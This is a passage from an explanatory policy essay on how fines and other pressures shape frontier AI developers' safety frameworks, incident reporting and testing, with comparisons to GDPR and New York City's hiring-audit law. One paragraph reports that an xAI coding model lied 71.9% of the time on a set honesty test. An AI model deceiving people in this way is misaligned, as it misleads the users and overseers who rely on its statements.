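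The EU's percentage is less severe for a fast-growing company because it applies to turnover in the previous financial year. A developer that has tripled its revenue since then faces a maximum fine of 1% of its current revenue.

### Promising less

The state laws give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. Frameworks have become weaker, but it is much harder to show that the penalties caused this.

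In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined 12 revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments. Claude models helped code the changes and then checked the coding, and no human besides Zhu coded them independently.

If penalties were the main reason developers weakened their frameworks, the share of revisions that did so should have risen once SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. This is weak evidence either way, because there were few revisions, and companies could have weakened their frameworks in late 2025 in anticipation of the law.

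The table shows some of the changes that Zhu documents.

| Developer | Before | After | The company's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test models | May use outside evaluators at its discretion | Did not mention the change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One danger threshold is AI that speeds up AI progress, "e.g. 2x" | The same threshold without a number | Had "sharpened" its definitions |
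| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discusses improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "To align with regulatory obligations" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pauses training if the required security isn't ready | Delays as needed only if it has a clear lead over competitors | Explained at length |
| Meta, 2026 | Does not release a high-risk model | May release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Listed in the change log |
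| xAI, June 2026 | Releases a model only if it lies less than half the time on a set test | Releases it if the risk is "acceptable" | Published none |

Microsoft's reduced review commitment is the clearest sign that a law can lead a developer to promise less. The company had promised two reviews a year, and SB 53 requires only one. The reduction is minor, but Microsoft itself linked it to regulation.

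The xAI case shows how a developer can benefit from a vague safety policy. About a week after publishing its numerical limit in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the day after California's governor signed SB 53. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The law was not yet in force, so nobody could fine the company. A similar release in early 2026 would have been an easy case for the attorney general, but since xAI changed its policy in June, he would have to prove that the risk was not "acceptable". xAI gave no reason for the change, so its motive is unknown.

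Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but the commitment was part of a voluntary policy, so the decision is poor evidence that companies weaken promises to avoid fines. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

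Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before SB 53 took effect, fits the incentive better. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. A company worried about penalties would draft its legal document this way, though any company's lawyers might do the same out of habit.

Frameworks were also vague before anyone could be fined for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score only 51% on their criteria, almost triple the median score. The penalties may make this vagueness harder to fix, because every precise promise now carries a legal risk.

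### Looking less hard for incidents

Incident-reporting duties start when a developer learns of an incident, or at least of facts that point to one. A developer that monitors its models closely will therefore discover more incidents and take on reporting duties that a less careful developer avoids.

Developers also have good reason to monitor, because an undetected fault can become much more expensive. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has cut back monitoring to avoid having to report problems, though such a decision would be hard to detect from outside.

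For comparison, the GDPR requires a company to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. According to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026), European authorities received an average of 443 notifications a day in the latest year, 22% more than the year before. Companies therefore report many breaches even though the duty begins only when they know of one. But the increase could reflect more cyberattacks rather than more honest reporting, and nobody knows how many breaches go unreported.

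Fines for late notification have been small. In 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly, and a few months later the Dutch regulator announced a €475,000 fine against Booking.com for reporting a breach 22 days late. Larger fines have usually covered other violations as well. The largest GDPR fine of 2025, €530 million against TikTok, concerned international data transfers, according to TechCentral.ie's *European GDPR fines totalled approximately €1.2bn in 2025* (2026). It made up about 44% of that year's total. If authorities treat late AI incident reports like late breach notifications, developers will pay far less than the 3% maximum.

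The Twitter decision also suggests a remedy for deliberate ignorance. Twitter's Irish company argued that it learned of the breach on 7 January 2019 and reported it the next day. The regulator found that it should have known by 3 January, because colleagues at its American parent had already assessed the problem and failed to tell it. An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning to a developer whose engineers knew of an incident but didn't tell the legal department. This wouldn't cover a company that missed an incident because it wasn't monitoring for one. For that, the law would need a separate duty to monitor, with its own penalty.

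Enforcement of privacy law also varies greatly between authorities. GDPR fines since 2018 total more than €7.1 billion in the EU but only £65 million in the United Kingdom, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. The UK kept almost the same law and similar maximum fines when it left the EU. Part of the gap exists because Ireland fines the many large technology companies that have their European headquarters there. Even so, a company judging its risk has to consider the authority's enforcement record as well as the statute.

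### Testing less

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A worrying test result can attract bad publicity, help someone who later sues, and trigger expensive safeguards under the company's own framework. A company can avoid these effects by neither promising nor running the test.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, has described this kind of pressure from inside a developer. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced a long pause. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the company can report risks more honestly now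 that a bad result has less severe consequences.

A pause of months or years would cost a developer far more than any fine in the state laws, so the fines probably create much weaker pressure. But Karnofsky's account shows a difficulty with raising penalties. If a heavy penalty depends on a test result, a company has a reason to avoid that result. A penalty for failing to run the test doesn't create that incentive.

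Leading developers have not visibly stopped testing so far. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to early June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and work with outside testers. Developers need tests to find faults before customers do, and some customers ask for the results.

A developer can also avoid publishing new test results by treating a new model as an update. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode and told the Midas Project that the mode ran on an existing model, so that model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had done additional safety tests. A week after releasing the mode, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the mode had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, users had a new frontier model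 for seven days without a published evaluation.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bans employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

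New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and it counts each day of use as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe $546,500.

Yet very few employers publish audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because many may not have used a tool it covers. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring decisions to be covered, and outsiders can't check, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

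Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and American lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The published tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private by deciding that the law didn't apply to them. The study could not establish which, but the second explanation is hard to dismiss because the rule lets companies decide whether to publish.

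The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's consumer department had missed, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). They called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

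On these figures, the department noticed about 6% of possible violations even at companies it examined. If it had examined every employer and collected the full penalty for each violation it noticed, the expected penalty for a year of unaudited use would have been about $33,000. The real figure was far lower because the department did little proactive checking. Complaints could hardly make up for this, because applicants often don't know that software screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

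The penalty makes an employer obtain an audit, but an audit can comply with the law and still miss bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes city guidance that seems to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women for the first job, and the reverse for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but when the data are merged, both groups have a selection rate of 45% and the ratio is 1.

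### Other things that developers have to fear

Critics of focusing narrowly on fines point out that a developer can lose much more in other ways. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns half of it from its newest model, that model brings in about $68 million a day. If an order kept the model off the market for 22 days, the lost revenue would about equal the EU's maximum fine.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued such an order, suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release and citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. It acted under export-control rules, which don't depend on the safety duties in the state laws. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) also describes a federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

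Lawsuits can be expensive too. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, and the damages a court can award have no ceiling like California's $1 million limit on penalties. The AI Office's power to inspect models and demand documents may also deter companies that might otherwise hope to hide a breach.

Reputation has already changed one developer's behavior. Anthropic says its voluntary policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, although no authority could have fined it for not building them. Karnofsky adds that publishing a report on these safeguards made staff more careful about weakening them, because they would have to explain the change in the next update.

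These pressures are weakest for breaches that have not yet hurt anyone. A government is unlikely to take a model off the market because a report was three days late. A court can't award compensation until someone has been harmed, and even then the victim has to prove what caused the harm. Inspections also depend on fines, since a company could otherwise turn inspectors away without penalty.

Damages also deter the worst accidents less than the amounts owed would suggest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers will be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay for all the harm they cause. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion in damage, its owners can lose only a tenth of that, so they have too little reason to prevent the accident. A penalty for skipping the test beforehand could supply some of the missing incentive.

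Concern for reputation restrains a company only if the public notices what it has done. Zhu found that the companies' own accounts fully identified just 36% of the significant changes to their frameworks. The companies were less open about changes that weakened the frameworks, failing to fully identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened them. Even changes the public knows about may draw too little criticism to matter. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and the companies have not restored them despite complaints from the institute's reviewers. Concern for reputation seems to lead companies to adopt moderately costly safeguards, such as filters, but not ones that could let a competitor take the lead.

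A small fine can add to these other pressures. A court's finding that a company broke the law is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's accusation, and it may help people who sue later. The low standard in SB 53 could also make a violation more damaging to a company's reputation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

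### Designing better penalties

In Becker's model, a fine deters a violation only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of paying. If the $50 billion company gains $40 million from skipping a test and has a 10% chance of paying, the fine has to be more than $400 million. An authority can't easily measure the gain, but it can look up the company's revenue. This is the main argument for scaling fines with revenue, as the EU does.

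The table compares this formula with others from enacted and rejected laws, assuming that the smaller company spent $200 million on computing power to train its model and the larger one spent $1 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Company with $1 billion in revenue | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million per violation (California's SB 53) | 0.1% of revenue | 0.002% |
| $1 million a day, for a breach of 100 days (FRONTIER Act) | 10% | 0.2% |
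| 10% of the cost of training compute (California's vetoed SB 1047) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3% of revenue (EU AI Act) | 3% | 3% |

Only the penalty set as a percentage of revenue affects both companies equally. Relative to revenue, the daily penalty is fifty times as heavy for the smaller company.

However, revenue is an imperfect basis for setting maximum fines. A start-up with a dangerous model and no customers would owe nothing if the maximum were only a percentage of revenue, which is why the EU sets an alternative maximum of €15 million. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so its $12 billion maximum has little to do with what it would gain by skipping a test. A regulator can correct for this when it sets the actual fine, but only if the maximum is high enough.

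Higher fines are also hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Both California and New York cut a proposed $10 million maximum to $1 million before their laws took effect.

Raising the chance of a fine may be easier than raising its amount. If an authority doubles the share of breaches it detects, the expected penalty doubles without any change to the statute. Audits, whistleblower protection and better-staffed agencies can help authorities detect more breaches. But a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $40 million gain even if detection were certain.

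A discount for companies that report their own breaches could counter the incentive to stay silent. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed such discounts in 1994. Suppose a developer that hides an incident has a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, an expected penalty of $10 million. If prompt reporting reduces the fine to $8 million, reporting is cheaper than hiding. The discount doesn't make a company look for incidents, though, so the law would also have to require monitoring.

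Regulators also have to consider fairness, which the simple model leaves out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even good safety management reduces risk without eliminating it, so regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. They could still reserve the heaviest fines for repeated or concealed breaches, so that a developer that hid ten incidents would pay close to the maximum and one that missed a single deadline would pay little.

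None of these changes would stop developers from weakening their own promises. Zhu proposes that companies list every significant change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. California already requires a justification for material changes, but a company can give general reasons without identifying each promise it has dropped. It would be easy to prove that a list was missing or false, so a legislature could fine companies for either without asking courts to judge the quality of their safety work.

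Gallagher goes further and wants independent experts, supervised by the government, to write minimum standards for the frameworks, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a critic of this approach, argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to choose the right standards. That is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a weaker objection to an expert body that can revise its list of tests every few months, provided the law penalizes developers for skipping a test on the current list.
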